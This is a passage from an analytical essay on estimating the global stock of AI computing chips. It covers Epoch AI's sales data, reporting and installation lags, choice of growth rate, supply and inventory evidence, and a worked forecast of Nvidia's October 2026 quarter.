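| Google | Broadcom's revenue to August 2, 2026 | September 2, 2026 | 4 months |
| Amazon | 1.4 million Trainium2 chips at about the end of 2025 | February 5, 2026 | 10 to 11 months |
| Cambricon | Units sold in 2025 | 2026 | 11 months |
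| Huawei | Analysts' estimates for 2025 | September 2025 for the most detailed | 11 months |
| AMD | Data center revenue to September 2025 | Late 2025 | 14 months |

The rows for Amazon, Cambricon, Huawei and AMD use the newest evidence in Epoch AI's written methodology, so the gaps they show are upper limits. AMD, for example, reports data center revenue every quarter, so newer totals exist. Epoch must also have some estimates newer than those in the methodology, because Li's growth figure runs to mid-2026.

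Broadcom's next fiscal quarter had ended on November 1, but the company was not due to report those results until December 9, according to EconoTimes' *Broadcom Results Put AI Demand and Capacity to the Test* (2026). That report would shorten the gap for TPUs from four months to about five weeks.

On December 6, the TPU data was probably missing the most computing power, even though Nvidia sells far more than Google buys. At 2 million H100e per quarter, Broadcom would have shipped about 2.8 million in the 126 days since August 2. Nvidia's results don't include computing power, but its Data Center revenue rose by 110% in a year. If computing power rose in proportion, Nvidia sold about 5.3 million H100e in its latest quarter and another 2.5 million in the 42 days since.

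These figures are rough, partly because they are based on the assumption that neither company's sales have grown since its last report. That assumption is probably less accurate for Broadcom. 24/7 Wall St.'s *Broadcom Q3 2026* (2026) puts Broadcom's AI semiconductor revenue at $16.7 billion for the quarter that ended in August, and the company's forecast for the next quarter was 30% higher.

### The delay between sale and operation

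Sales data are published late, so a reported total is lower than the number of chips sold to date. Buyers also take time to install chips, and that delay alone would make the total higher than the number running.

Epoch AI assumes that Nvidia's chips start running between half a quarter and two quarters after Nvidia records the revenue, with a median of about one quarter. If every chip takes *D* years to start running, the chips running today are those sold at least *D* years ago, so the formula for the unreported share also gives the share of sold chips that are not running yet. With growth of 2.5 times a year, that share is 11% for a delay of half a quarter, 20% for one quarter and 37% for two.

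A sales total that is three months out of date understates the number of chips sold, but if installation also takes three months, it is about right for the number running. On December 6, Nvidia's data were only six weeks old, so at the median installation delay its reported total would have been about 13% higher than the number running. Adding six weeks of sales to the total would increase that error.

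The delay between when a chip is counted and when it starts running varies by designer. Epoch's TPU figures count chips when Broadcom makes them, before Google receives them, so the delay is probably longer. Amazon's "landed" chips may already have been running when they were counted. If so, it would be a mistake to subtract any for installation.

Epoch's range is also an assumption, which it made for a model that converts OpenAI's gigawatts into chips. A longer delay means more of the chips added in 2025 were Hoppers, which do less computing per watt than Blackwells. By itself, uncertainty about the delay puts the estimated computing power per megawatt anywhere from 17% below the central figure to 16% above it.

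The delay between a chip's delivery and its use could get longer. Broadcom's chief executive, Hock Tan, told analysts in September 2026 that the company could ship "significantly more" chips than it was forecasting, but questioned whether customers would deploy them "on a timely basis". CRN reports that he based the forecast partly on the availability of data center sites. If Broadcom ships chips before sites are ready, the gap between the number sold and the number in use will grow. Holding them back until then would leave fewer chips idle after delivery.

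### Old vintages that stay online

The last step, noticing an update, can take longer than all the others, because old figures stay online, often without a warning that they are out of date. On December 2, 2026, an Epoch AI page on the growth of computing capacity still showed the rows from January 28, and its Nvidia data were 402 days old. If the stock grew 2.5-fold a year, a reader who took the page's total as current would have missed about 64% of the stock.

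The page also still had the old Trainium2 count, which Epoch AI had corrected more than eight months earlier.

Its headline growth rate of 3.3 times a year was out of date as well. Josh You had since given a lower rate of about 2.5 in *New global AI computing capacity is doubling every 9 months*, and both figures were on Epoch's website at the same time. The rates differ partly because they cover different years, but someone who found only the older page would have no reason to suspect that a newer estimate existed.

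Other pages had the same problem. Epoch AI's *Estimating the costs of AI chip production* still included the January rows in August 2026. In July, Epoch AI's methodology still described October 2025 as "the most recent quarter", although Nvidia had since reported two more. In mid-November, Epoch's front page still listed the quarter ending in July as Nvidia's latest fiscal quarter, which stopped being true on November 17.

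An update date doesn't show how recent the estimates are. You and colleagues describe the database's download file as "updated daily", but exporting a file every day doesn't add new estimates to it. The date on the download page, November 24, is more useful, but it doesn't show which quarter the data reach or which companies' figures changed. A reader has to check the end dates of the last rows and whether Epoch AI has marked them as incomplete. Epoch's analysis of performance per dollar was better on this point, because it ended the series in the fourth quarter of 2025 and explained that later sales estimates were not yet complete.

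Estimators can also make mistakes by relying on their own old data. Epoch AI's database of AI chip owners calculates its "Other" category by subtracting the chips of named owners from Nvidia's total. Because of what Epoch called "stale and inconsistent data", it had not properly subtracted Oracle's chips, so it counted some of them under both Oracle and "Other". This raised the world total by around 1 million H100e, or about 5%, until Epoch corrected it on April 15, 2026. The correction brought the total back in line with the sales database, so comparing the two totals would have revealed the mistake earlier.

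## Growth rates and what follows from choosing one

Estimating today's stock from the last reported quarter requires multiplying by a growth rate. Epoch has published several, ranging from 2.3 to about 6 times a year. Most are compatible because they describe different quantities or different years, but using the wrong one can cause a larger error than any error in the chip counts.

### Fitting a line to quarterly sales

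Sales that grow by the same percentage every quarter form a steepening curve on an ordinary graph, but their logarithms form a straight line. Epoch AI therefore takes the logarithm of each quarter's sales in H100e and fits a straight line through the results, a method that statisticians call log-linear regression:

ln(sales) = *a* + *b* × *t*

Here *t* counts quarters, *a* sets the height of the line and *b* is its slope. If *y* is the logarithm of sales and a bar marks an average, the best-fitting slope is

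*b* = Σ(*t* − *t̄*)(*y* − *ȳ*) ÷ Σ(*t* − *t̄*)²

The annual growth factor is then *g* = e^(4*b*), because a year has four quarters. The doubling time in months is 12 × ln 2 ÷ ln *g*.

The table applies this to the seven complete quarters from 2024 on in the late January 2026 database. Sales are in millions of H100e.

| Quarter | Sales | Logarithm | Sales on the fitted line |
|---|---|---|---|
| Q1 2024 | 0.92 | −0.08 | 0.89 |
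| Q2 2024 | 1.12 | 0.11 | 1.15 |
| Q3 2024 | 1.36 | 0.31 | 1.47 |
| Q4 2024 | 1.90 | 0.64 | 1.89 |
| Q1 2025 | 2.72 | 1.00 | 2.43 |
| Q2 2025 | 3.05 | 1.11 | 3.12 |
| Q3 2025 | 3.89 | 1.36 | 4.01 |

The slope is 0.25, so sales grew about 28% per quarter, or 2.7 times a year, and doubled every eight months or so.

Quarters at either end of the period affect the slope most because they are furthest from the average date, so an incomplete final quarter distorts it especially badly. Adding the incomplete fourth quarter of 2025 to the seven above would cut the growth rate from 2.7 to 1.8 times a year.

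### What the interval around the slope leaves out

Epoch calculates its 90% interval from the slope's standard error, which depends on the number of quarters and how far they scatter around the line. For the seven quarters above, the same calculation gives 2.5 to 3.0 times a year. This range would cover the true rate 90% of the time if sales followed one constant trend and each quarter departed from it independently, but neither condition holds very well.

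An error that affects every quarter by the same percentage doesn't change the estimated growth rate. If Epoch's prices were all 10% too high, for example, every sales figure would be too low by the same percentage. An error that grows over time does change the rate, and Nvidia's statement about Hopper and Blackwell shipments suggests there is one. Epoch seems to have counted slightly too many of the older Hopper chips and too few of the newer Blackwell chips. Scaling the Hopper rows down and the Blackwell rows up to match Nvidia's figures raises the growth rate since 2024 from 2.7 to about 3.0, the top of the interval.

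The correction to Amazon's Trainium2 count removed many chips, but it removed them from both years, so the fitted growth rate is still 2.7.

The quarters aren't independent either, because Epoch spreads each of Nvidia's fiscal quarters over two calendar quarters. This smooths out sudden jumps, so the points lie closer to the line than actual sales would, and the interval is too narrow.

The most serious omission is a change of trend, which shows up clearly in a longer fit. A single line fitted to all complete quarters from the second quarter of 2022 to the third quarter of 2025 is above actual sales in late 2022 and early 2023, below them for the next eight quarters, and above them again in the last two. Random scatter would rarely produce such long runs. In the third quarter of 2025 the line is at 5.1 million H100e, but sales were 3.9 million, so an extrapolation from the line instead of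 from the last reported quarter would start about 30% too high.

### The published rates side by side

| Growth per year | Doubling time | What grew | Period | Designers | Published |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2.3 times (2.2–2.5) | 10 months | Stock | 2019 to 2024 | Nvidia | February 2025 |
| 3.3 times (2.7–4.1) | 7 months | Quarterly sales | 2022 to late 2025 | Nvidia and Google, with AMD, Huawei and Amazon from 2024 | January 2026 |
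| About 6 times | 5 months | Quarterly sales | 2023 | Nvidia and Google | October 2026 |
| About 2.5 times | 9 months | Quarterly sales | 2024 to about mid-2026 | All that Epoch tracks | October 2026 |
| 2.6 times | 9 months | Stock | Mid-2025 to mid-2026 | All that Epoch tracks | November 2026 |

The oldest rate, for the Nvidia series, comes from a different method. Epoch AI took the mix of chips from a database of AI supercomputers that covered about 20% of Nvidia's data center revenue, and scaled it up to match the total. It also subtracted chips as they failed, assuming an average life of five years. Epoch estimated the uncertainty in the growth rate with a *bootstrap*, drawing 500 random resamples of the supercomputers in its database, recalculating the rate for each, and reporting the range of results. A standard error would mean little for this series, because each point in a running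 total includes all the earlier points.

The range of 2.2 to 2.5 is for average growth over the whole period, and single years fell outside it. In the same data, the stock of Nvidia chips grew by a factor of about 1.7 in 2023 and 2.7 in 2024.

According to its description of the method, Epoch AI fitted the trend behind the 3.3 figure to quarterly sales. The figure is easy to misread as growth in the stock, because Epoch AI introduces it as growth in "total available computing capacity". A news summary, *global ai compute capacity doubles every seven months* (2026), reported it as growth in chip *production capacity*, a third quantity that nobody had measured.

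Two other Epoch AI trends have the same doubling times but don't measure world sales. Epoch AI reports that the record for the largest single data center has doubled every seven months since August 2024, and it estimated in an earlier newsletter that the performance of leading AI supercomputers doubled every nine months. "Doubling every seven months" could therefore refer to either the world's chip sales or the largest single data center.

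### When the stock and sales grow at the same rate

If sales have grown by a constant factor *g* for a long time, the stock grows by the same factor. Adding up all past sales gives

stock = current annual rate of sales ÷ ln *g*

so the stock is always the same multiple of current sales. At 2.5 times a year, it equals about 13 months of sales at the latest pace.

The stock and sales grow at different rates after sales growth changes, because the stock still includes chips sold under the old trend. Suppose sales had long grown sixfold a year, and then growth suddenly slowed to 2.5-fold a year.

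| Year after the slowdown | Growth of sales | Growth of the stock |
|---|---|---|
| First | 2.5 times | 3.9 times |
| Second | 2.5 times | 2.9 times |
| Third | 2.5 times | 2.6 times |

The actual stock followed a similar path. In the January database, the combined stock of Nvidia's and Google's chips grew by a factor of 3.6 during 2024. The world stock tripled in 2025 and, by Li's figure, grew by a factor of 2.6 in the year to mid-2026. The stock's growth rate would have fallen over these years even if sales had grown at a steady rate since the start of 2024, so the decline in growth isn't evidence of a new slowdown.

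Because of the same lag, the stock responds slowly when sales weaken. If sales had been growing 2.5-fold a year and then stopped growing, the stock would still grow 1.9-fold over the next year.

When sales accelerate, the stock instead grows more slowly than sales, which explains most of the gap between the 2.3 and 3.3 figures. Nvidia's quarterly sales grew by a factor of about 3.1 a year between the second quarter of 2022 and the last quarter of 2024. Its stock, including the roughly 330,000 H100e sold before 2022, grew by a factor of only about 2.6 a year over nearly the same period, because the older chips made up much of the starting total. Leaving out other designers explains little of the gap, since Nvidia's quarterly sales alone, fitted from 2022 through the third quarter of 2025, grew by a factor of 3.3 a year.

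### Testing the 3.3 figure

Epoch's sales data for AMD, Huawei and Amazon begin in the first quarter of 2024, so part of that quarter's increase in total sales comes from adding these companies to the database. With them included, world sales rose by 73% from the previous quarter, while combined sales for Nvidia and Google rose by 30%.

Epoch AI thought the effect on the growth rate was likely minimal, because the three companies accounted for under 10% of chip production as of that quarter. In its own data, they made up 25% of the quarter's sales. The lower figure may refer to the running total since 2022, of which they made up 9%, but the trend is fitted to quarterly sales, so 25% is the relevant share. The later cut to the Trainium2 figures lowers it to about 22%, if Amazon's 2024 deliveries were spread evenly over the year.

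Refitting the January rows shows how much the choice of data matters:

| Sales included | Growth per year |
|---|---|
| All designers, complete quarters from Q2 2022 | 3.9 times |
| Nvidia and Google only, same quarters | 3.55 times |
| All designers from Q2 2022, with the unfinished Q4 2025 | 3.4 times |
| All designers, complete quarters from Q1 2024 | 2.7 times |
| Nvidia and Google only, complete quarters from Q1 2024 | 2.9 times |

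Removing the three late entrants lowers the long-run rate from 3.9 to 3.55. Filling in the missing years by assuming the three companies had always had a quarter of the market gives a rate of about 3.5. The jump in coverage therefore adds roughly 0.4 to the rate, but starting the fit in 2024 makes a much bigger difference. From 2024 on, leaving out the late entrants *raises* the rate, since their combined sales grew more slowly than Nvidia's and Google's.

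None of the refits gives exactly 3.3, and fitting only the complete quarters gives a 90% interval of 3.5 to 4.3, which excludes it. The 3.3 figure had appeared in the news summary by January 18, ten days before Epoch generated the rows now shown beside the figure, so Epoch must have fitted an older version of the data. Epoch may also have included an unfinished quarter. Including one when fitting the January rows gives 3.4, with an interval of about 2.8 to 4.0, close to what Epoch published. If so, two mistakes partly cancelled, because the jump in coverage pushed the rate up and the unfinished quarter pulled it down.

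Even a perfect fit over this period would be a poor guide to 2026, because it averages very different years. Nvidia's and Google's combined sales grew 5.9 times between the last quarters of 2022 and 2023, in line with Epoch AI's figure of roughly 6. Developers were rushing to buy the new H100 after the release of ChatGPT and GPT-4. The two companies' combined sales grew 2.9 times in the following year.

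### What a wrong rate costs

If an estimator extrapolates over *L* years with a growth factor of *g′* when the true factor is *g*, the result is off by a factor of

(*g′* ÷ *g*)ᴸ

The starting figure cancels out, so the formula works for either sales or the stock, as long as the growth rate is for the same quantity.

| Rate used | True rate | Error after half a year | After one year | After three years |
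|---|---|---|---|---|
| 3.3 | 2.5 | +15% | +32% | +130% |
| 2.6 | 2.5 | +2% | +4% | +12% |
| 2.5 | 2.1 | +9% | +19% | +69% |
| 2.3 | 2.5 | −4% | −8% | −22% |

Confusing the 2.5 and 2.6 figures makes almost no difference. Using 3.3 when the correct figure is 2.5 causes a tolerable error over a couple of missing quarters, but it more than doubles the estimate over three years, so the choice matters a great deal for forecasts of training compute.

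The first half of 2026 provides a rough test of the two rates. Starting from a stock of about 20 million H100e at the end of 2025, growth of 2.5x per year gives 31.6 million by the middle of 2026, and growth of 3.3x per year gives 36.3 million. The estimate based on Li's growth figure is about 32 million, which clearly fits the lower rate better. All of these numbers ultimately come from Epoch's database, so the test can't show whether the estimated size of the stock is right.

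### Whether growth is still slowing

The drop from about 6 to 2.5 times a year is not in dispute, but it is less clear whether growth has slowed further since 2024. Epoch AI finds some evidence that it has, but says the evidence is not statistically significant and the slowdown may be a lull between chip generations. Nvidia had begun shipping Rubin, the generation after Blackwell, but had recorded no revenue from it by the quarter that ended in July 2026.

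With so few quarters, the lack of a statistically significant slowdown is only weak evidence that growth hasn't slowed. One way to test for a slowdown is to fit a curve that can bend and check whether the bend is distinguishable from zero. If ten quarters, from the start of 2024 to mid-2026, scattered around the trend as much as the seven in the first table, a fall in annual growth from 3.0 to about 2.1 times over the period would only just be significant at the 10% level. A slowdown that matters a great deal to forecasters could therefore easily go undetected.

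The stock figures may show a slowdown of about that size. If the stock rose from 20 million to 32 million H100e in the first half of 2026, companies sold about 12 million in those six months. They had sold about 5.5 million in the first half of 2025, after the Trainium2 correction, so sales grew by a factor of only about 2.2. This estimate is fragile because it depends on the difference between two uncertain totals. If the true stock in mid-2026 was 34 million, just 6% higher, sales grew by a factor of 2.5 and there was no slowdown.

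#### The case for a lull

A pause between generations is plausible because so much of the growth has come from better chips. Epoch AI attributes the trend to both rising production and more powerful chips. In the January rows, the number of chips sold per quarter rose by 55% between the first quarter of 2024 and the third quarter of 2025, while the average chip became 2.7 times as powerful. Without new chip models, computing power would have grown only as fast as the number of chips, about 1.3 times a year.

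These improvements arrive unevenly. As Nvidia moved from Hopper to Blackwell between the third quarter of 2024 and the first quarter of 2025, the computing power it sold doubled, while spending rose only about 24% at Epoch's central prices. Over the next two quarters, spending rose another 24% and computing power sold rose 40%. The switch was mostly over by early 2026, so further growth had to come mainly from higher spending. On this view, growth should pick up again once Rubin makes up a large share of sales.

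The argument's weakness is that almost any slow period can be explained as a lull before the next generation of chips. The argument also assumes that Rubin will improve on Blackwell in the measure Epoch uses. A chip whose main advantages were memory or 4-bit arithmetic would add less to a total measured in H100e.

#### TPUs in 2026

A smooth trend can be a poor description of one designer's sales. Google's TPU sales were about 0.98 million H100e in the last quarter of 2025 and about 1 million in Broadcom's fiscal second quarter, which ended on May 3, 2026. They then doubled to 2 million in the fiscal third quarter. Epoch AI confirms that this doubling is between fiscal quarters. Annualizing it would give growth of 16 times a year, while annualizing the earlier change would give almost none. TPU shipments were about 2.9 times those in the same months of 2025, which is not far from the world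 trend.

Based on You's rounded figures, the average TPU rose from about 2.1 to 2.5 H100e. The new average is slightly above the v7's 2.3, which is consistent with Broadcom having started to ship the v8i.

Broadcom's revenue supports a large increase, though not necessarily a doubling. Telecompaper's *Broadcom Q2 semiconductor revenue from AI climbs 143%* gives AI semiconductor revenue of $10.8 billion for the second quarter, and the third quarter's $16.7 billion was 55% higher. If a dollar bought about as much TPU computing power in both quarters, a doubling would require spending on TPUs to double too, and their share of Broadcom's AI revenue to rise by nearly a third in three months. That could have happened, because Anthropic was taking large deliveries, and the newest TPUs may also cost less per unit of computing power. The doubling depends on Epoch's assumptions about share and price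 as well as on reported revenue.

The increase in TPU sales was big enough to affect the world total. Companies sold roughly 6 million H100e per quarter in the first half of 2026, so an extra million from TPUs would raise world sales by about 17% even if nobody else sold more. By comparison, growth of 2.5 times a year is equivalent to about 26% per quarter.

Other revenue figures are also evidence against a lasting slowdown. 24/7 Wall St. reports that Broadcom's AI revenue grew 143% year over year in its second quarter and 221% in its third. Nvidia's Data Center revenue, which includes networking, rose 110%, but that figure came too late for Epoch's October analysis.

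For now, 2.5 times a year is the best single rate for extrapolating either sales or the stock, with a reasonable range of about 2.1 to 3.0. The lower end allows for a slowdown that the data can't yet rule out, and the upper end for an undercount of Blackwell. Over half a year, using either end instead of 2.5 changes the forecast by no more than 10%. Over three years, it lowers the forecast by as much as 41% or raises it by as much as 73%.

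## Evidence about quarters not yet reported

Some evidence exists about the months since the last reported quarter, although none of it is a count of chips sold. Continuing a trend from that quarter does not use this evidence.

| Evidence | What it measures | Timing compared with chip sales | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|---|
| Company guidance | Revenue a company expects | Up to a quarter ahead | Usually too low, and not split by chip |
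| Wafers, packaging and memory | Parts going into chips | 8 to 10 weeks ahead | The parts needed per chip vary |
| Inventory | Cost of parts and unsold chips | About a quarter ahead | Some chips may not sell |
| Capital spending | What large buyers pay for data centers | Payments about two months behind, plans up to a year ahead | Includes buildings and misses many buyers |
| Satellite images and permits | Data center capacity | About a quarter behind, plans years ahead | Covers under half of the total |

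### Company guidance

*Guidance* is a company's forecast of its own revenue, usually for the coming quarter. The forecast Nvidia published on November 17, 2026 runs through January 31, 2027, 75 days later. The table compares some earlier forecasts with results, using total revenue for Nvidia and AI semiconductor revenue for Broadcom.

| Company | Quarter ended | Forecast | Result | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|---|
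| Nvidia | October 2025 | $54.0 billion | $57.0 billion | +6% |
| Nvidia | October 2026 | $108.0 billion | $115.8 billion | +7% |
| Broadcom | November 2025 | $6.2 billion | About $6.5 billion | +4% |
| Broadcom | May 2026 | $10.7 billion | $10.8 billion | +1% |

Broadcom's latest quarterly forecast for AI chip revenue is $21.7 billion, 236% above the same quarter a year earlier, according to Fierce Network's *Broadcom predicts AI chip revenue to double in 2027*. This implies revenue of about $6.5 billion in the earlier quarter, for which Broadcom had forecast $6.2 billion, according to Counterpoint Research.

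Four quarters are a small sample, but companies have a reason to forecast low, because investors punish them for missing targets. Nvidia gave a range of plus or minus 2% for the October 2026 quarter, and the result was 5% above the top of that range. An estimator should therefore treat guidance as closer to a minimum than a central estimate and not use the company's range as a 90% interval.

Nvidia's guidance also assumes no Data Center compute revenue from China, so any such sales would add to the forecast. According to secwatch.observer, Nvidia expects a gross margin of 71% to 72% in the current quarter, down from about 75%, which means about 13% more production cost per dollar of revenue. This could reflect more expensive parts, in which case a dollar of revenue may still represent the same number of chips, or lower prices, in which case it represents more chips.

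Converting Broadcom's guidance into a chip count takes more steps. Epoch AI used the $10.7 billion forecast to estimate TPU shipments in the first quarter of 2026. It subtracted 40% for networking and assumed that TPUs made up 85% of the rest, leaving about $5.5 billion. Using its models of price and product mix, it converted this into 441,000 TPUs, with a 90% interval of 261,000 to 628,000. The revenue forecast was only 1% too low, but the top of the interval is 2.4 times the bottom. Networking was about a third of AI revenue in the previous quarter, and if that share had not changed, TPU revenue would have been 11% higher.

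Companies occasionally forecast further ahead. Fortune (2026) reported that Nvidia expected revenue to grow 70% in fiscal 2028, which begins in early 2027, while analysts expected 44%. For the computing power Nvidia sells to grow 2.5-fold on 70% more revenue, each dollar would have to buy about 47% more computing power. A new generation of chips could make that possible, but the revenue forecast doesn't show that it will happen.

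### Wafers, packaging and memory

A manufacturer, usually TSMC, cuts each 12-inch silicon wafer into dozens of logic dies, and CoWoS packaging then joins the dies to high-bandwidth memory. Epoch AI's *AI chip components documentation* describes a database of how much of each component the four largest American chip designers used from 2024 through 2025.

Epoch AI assumes that TSMC completes a chip's logic wafer about 10 weeks before the chip is sold, and that packaging and memory are used about 8 weeks before the sale. The plausible ranges are 8 to 14 weeks for logic, 6 to 10 for packaging and 8 to 16 for memory.

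A quarter has 13 weeks. If sales are spread evenly, chips sold in the first 10 weeks of a quarter used wafers completed in the previous quarter. Epoch therefore assigns 10/13 of logic use, or 77%, to the quarter before the sale and the rest to the quarter of the sale. For packaging and memory, the same reasoning gives 8/13, or 62%, which Epoch rounds to two-thirds:

packaging used in a quarter = ⅓ × that quarter's chip sales + ⅔ × the next quarter's chip sales

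Of a million chips sold from October through December, Epoch counts about 667,000 as packaged from July through September. Packaging data for one quarter are therefore mostly about chips sold in the next, though the time suppliers take to prepare their reports uses up some of packaging's 8-week lead over sales.

When Epoch used the formula to estimate packaging use in the last quarter of 2025 for its own database, it needed chip sales for the first quarter of 2026, which it did not have for every company. For Amazon, it projected sales of 390,000 Trainium2 chips by extending a trend of 17% growth per quarter. The newest component estimates therefore aren't independent evidence of the chip sales used to calculate them.

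#### Supply as a ceiling

Chip sales can't outpace the supply of parts for long, so comparing the estimated use of parts with their estimated supply can show that a chip count is too high.

| Part | How Epoch estimates supply | Four designers' share, 2025 | Share, last quarter of 2025 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Logic wafers (3–5 nm) | TSMC's wafer revenue divided by price | About 10% | Not given |
| CoWoS packaging | Analysts' reports of capacity | About 87% | 84% |
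| High-bandwidth memory | Memory makers' revenue and market shares | About 90% | 97% |

Logic wafer supply doesn't give a useful upper limit on AI chip production, because AI chips use so few of the wafers. Packaging was the tightest limit in late 2024 and early 2025, when the four designers used 98% to 99% of capacity. TSMC then expanded packaging capacity quickly, and memory became the tighter limit.

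The packaging figures provide a check on the earlier estimate that companies sold about 12 million H100e in the first half of 2026. About 11.6 million of that would have come from the four designers.

1. Chips sold in the last quarter of 2025 went through packaging from about early August to early November. Interpolating between the reported capacities gives room for about 183,000 packaging wafers, of which the designers used about 85%, or 155,000.
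2. They sold about 4.4 million H100e that quarter, or about 28 per wafer.
3. Chips sold in the first half of 2026 went through packaging from about early November to early May, when TSMC had room for about 437,000 wafers.
4. At the same output per wafer, that is enough for about 12.3 million H100e.

The estimate fits within capacity, but only if the designers used about 94% of it. If the stock had reached 34 million H100e by mid-2026, the level at which the apparent slowdown disappears, they would have needed about 110%. This is weak evidence that growth really did slow, because a 10% error in capacity or in output per wafer would remove the conflict.

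Memory supply is harder to use as a ceiling on computing power, because H100e doesn't account for memory. Switching entirely from B200s to B300s takes 50% more memory but adds nothing to the H100e total. Epoch also measures memory supply in dollars, so a price increase can look like extra supply.

Memory sales can also rise for reasons unrelated to the next quarter's chips. In the last quarter of 2024, buyers other than the four designers took about 36% of the memory supply, up sharply from the quarter before. Chinese companies were reportedly stockpiling memory before American export controls took effect.

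The supply estimates also have errors. SemiAnalysis's figures for TSMC's 3-nanometer wafers in 2025 are a little lower than Epoch's in every quarter. Epoch is more confident in its annual memory totals than in its quarterly ones. Its simulation gives only about a 5% chance that the four designers' estimated memory use exceeded supply over all of 2025.

Nvidia's supply commitments, the value of what it has promised to buy from suppliers, are a longer-range indicator. They rose from $279 billion to $390 billion in one quarter, according to secwatch.observer. At the October quarter's production costs, $390 billion would cover more than three years of sales. Nvidia evidently expects to sell much more per quarter, but the total doesn't show when the parts will arrive.

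### Inventory

In January 2026 Nvidia held $21.4 billion of inventory, which Epoch AI breaks down into $3.8 billion of raw materials, $8.8 billion of unfinished products and $8.8 billion of finished ones. Accountants record inventory at production cost, so an estimator has to subtract the share that belongs to other products and divide the rest by what a chip costs to make. Dividing by the selling price would give far too few chips.

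Epoch AI assumes that most of Nvidia's finished and nearly finished chips will sell within about a quarter. The main exception is the H200. Reuters reported that Nvidia had about 700,000 H200s in stock at the end of 2025, probably intended for China once exports were approved. Their combined computing power equals about 24% of what Nvidia sold in the last quarter of 2025. In a separate analysis of memory bandwidth, Epoch estimated total H200 production at about 2 million, so over a third of all H200s may have been unsold.

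The H200s account for about $2.4 billion of the finished inventory, using Epoch's production cost figure of $3,480 per chip. An estimator who assumed that this $2.4 billion of inventory was B200s, which cost about $6,400 each to make, would expect about 380,000 extra chips, or nearly 1 million H100e, to reach customers soon.

Some chips never sell. After the United States restricted exports of the H20 in April 2025, Nvidia wrote off $1.9 billion of inventory, which Epoch estimates was 600,000 to 700,000 chips. AMD's finished inventory roughly doubled during 2025, from $1.1 billion to $2.2 billion, but its AI chip revenue then fell in the first quarter of 2026.

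Nvidia's total inventory has still been a good guide to its next quarter. The table uses the accounts Nvidia published in August 2026 and the results it reported in November. The April balance is calculated from the change in inventory in its cash flow statement.

| Date | Inventory | Production cost of next quarter's sales | Cost as a share of inventory |
|---|---|---|---|
| January 25, 2026 | $21.4 billion | $20.5 billion | 96% |
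| April 26, 2026 | $25.8 billion | $24.1 billion | 93% |
| July 26, 2026 | $31.6 billion | $29.2 billion | 92% |

Three quarters are too few to establish a rule, and more expensive memory would raise the value of inventory without adding chips. There is no similar figure for Google or Amazon, because outside partners handle their chip manufacturing and unfinished chips don't appear on the two companies' balance sheets.

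### Buyers and buildings

Microsoft, Amazon, Alphabet, Meta and Oracle report their capital spending every quarter, and some forecast it for the year. Epoch used Amazon's forecast of $200 billion for 2026 as one check on its Trainium2 projection. But capital spending covers land, buildings, power equipment and Amazon's warehouses as well as chips, so it is more useful for estimating a rough growth rate than for counting chips.

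Cash payments also come after the sale. Customers owed Nvidia $63.1 billion at the end of July 2026, about 60 days of its revenue. A purchase therefore tends to appear in figures for cash spending about two months after it appears in Nvidia's accounts.

The larger problem in 2026 was that sales to other buyers were growing faster. According to secwatch.observer, Nvidia's Data Center revenue in the October quarter was $60.1 billion from the largest cloud and internet companies and $47.5 billion from everyone else, with the latter up 195% in a year. Those figures imply that sales to the largest buyers grew by about 71%, compared with 110% for the division as a whole. An estimator who tracked only the largest buyers' spending would have missed much of the growth.

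Past spending may also become a worse guide to future spending. In June 2026, Epoch AI projected that the five companies' cash capital spending would exceed the cash from their operations in the third quarter. After that, further growth in spending would depend on cash reserves and borrowing as well as on demand for AI.

Satellite images show buildings and cooling equipment, and permits often give power capacity. Epoch uses these to estimate how much computing power a site can hold. An operating site mostly confirms past chip sales, because chips take about a quarter to install. A site under construction shows where future chips might go.

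The projections depend on sites opening on schedule. Epoch AI's data from June 2026 list 56 sites, which together held about 7.7 million H100e at that time. Epoch projected another 5.1 million by the end of the year, an annualized growth rate of about 2.5 times. Nearly a fifth of the increase was expected at one site, QTS Cedar Rapids, which had no chips running in May. A delay of a few months there would lower the year-end figure by about 1 million H100e without changing how many chips companies had sold.

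Growth in the tracked total can also mislead, because Epoch keeps adding sites. Going from 56 sites in June to 86 in September raises the total even if nobody installs a chip. The tracked sites held about 44% of the world total in September, so estimating that total also requires a guess about the rest. This kind of guess caused most of the Trainium2 error.

### Estimating Nvidia's October quarter from August

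As of August 26, 2026, Nvidia had reported sales only through July 26. An estimate for the next quarter, July 27 to October 25, could have started from either a trend or the new guidance.

Both methods need a product mix and a price. TrendForce (2026) forecast in April that Blackwell would make up over 70% of Nvidia's high-end shipments in 2026, led by the B300. For simplicity, suppose all the chips were Blackwells, 80% B300s and 20% B200s, the mix Epoch assumed for Nvidia's unfinished chips in January. Epoch's central prices then give an average of $41,800 per chip.

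Data Center revenue was $89.0 billion in the quarter that had just ended. If 80% of that was Compute revenue and 97% of Compute revenue was hardware, hardware revenue was $69.1 billion, or about 1.65 million chips and 4.18 million H100e. Epoch's published growth rate at the time was 3.3 times a year, or about 35% per quarter, which gives 5.63 million H100e for the next quarter.

The guidance calculation goes as follows:

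1. Nvidia forecast total revenue of $108.0 billion.
2. Data Center had brought in 92.5% of revenue in the previous quarter. The same share gives $99.9 billion.
3. The Compute and hardware shares reduce this to $77.5 billion.
4. Dividing by $41,800 gives 1.85 million chips, or 4.69 million H100e.

In November, Nvidia reported $107.6 billion of Data Center revenue. With the same mix and price, that corresponds to 5.05 million H100e. This is a little below the 5.3 million given earlier for the same quarter because it uses the newer, lower Compute share. The table adds some other estimates that could have been made in August.

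| Method | H100e | Difference from result |
|---|---|---|
| Computing power grows 3.3 times a year | 5.63 million | +11% |
| Computing power grows 2.7 times a year, the fit since 2024 | 5.36 million | +6% |
| Data Center revenue keeps growing as in the past year | 5.07 million | 0% |
| Guidance | 4.69 million | −7% |
| Guidance plus 5.6%, as in the same quarter of 2025 | 4.95 million | −2% |
| July inventory, using the two earlier ratios and the forecast margin | 4.98 million | −1% |
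| Reported revenue | 5.05 million | |

Nvidia's revenue guidance, taken at face value, predicted the quarter's revenue less accurately than a simple trend in its past revenue. After a correction for Nvidia's habit of forecasting low, guidance was about as accurate as the trend. The trend worked because growth was steady that quarter, and guidance should be more useful when growth changes suddenly.

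The comparison tests only the revenue estimates, because every row uses the same chip mix and price. Nvidia did not report how many chips it sold, and its new Rubin systems had begun to ship. If Rubin brought in 20% of hardware revenue and each dollar spent on it bought 1.5 times as much computing power as a dollar spent on the other hardware, the true total was 10% higher, and the 2.7 trend came closer to it than the guidance did.

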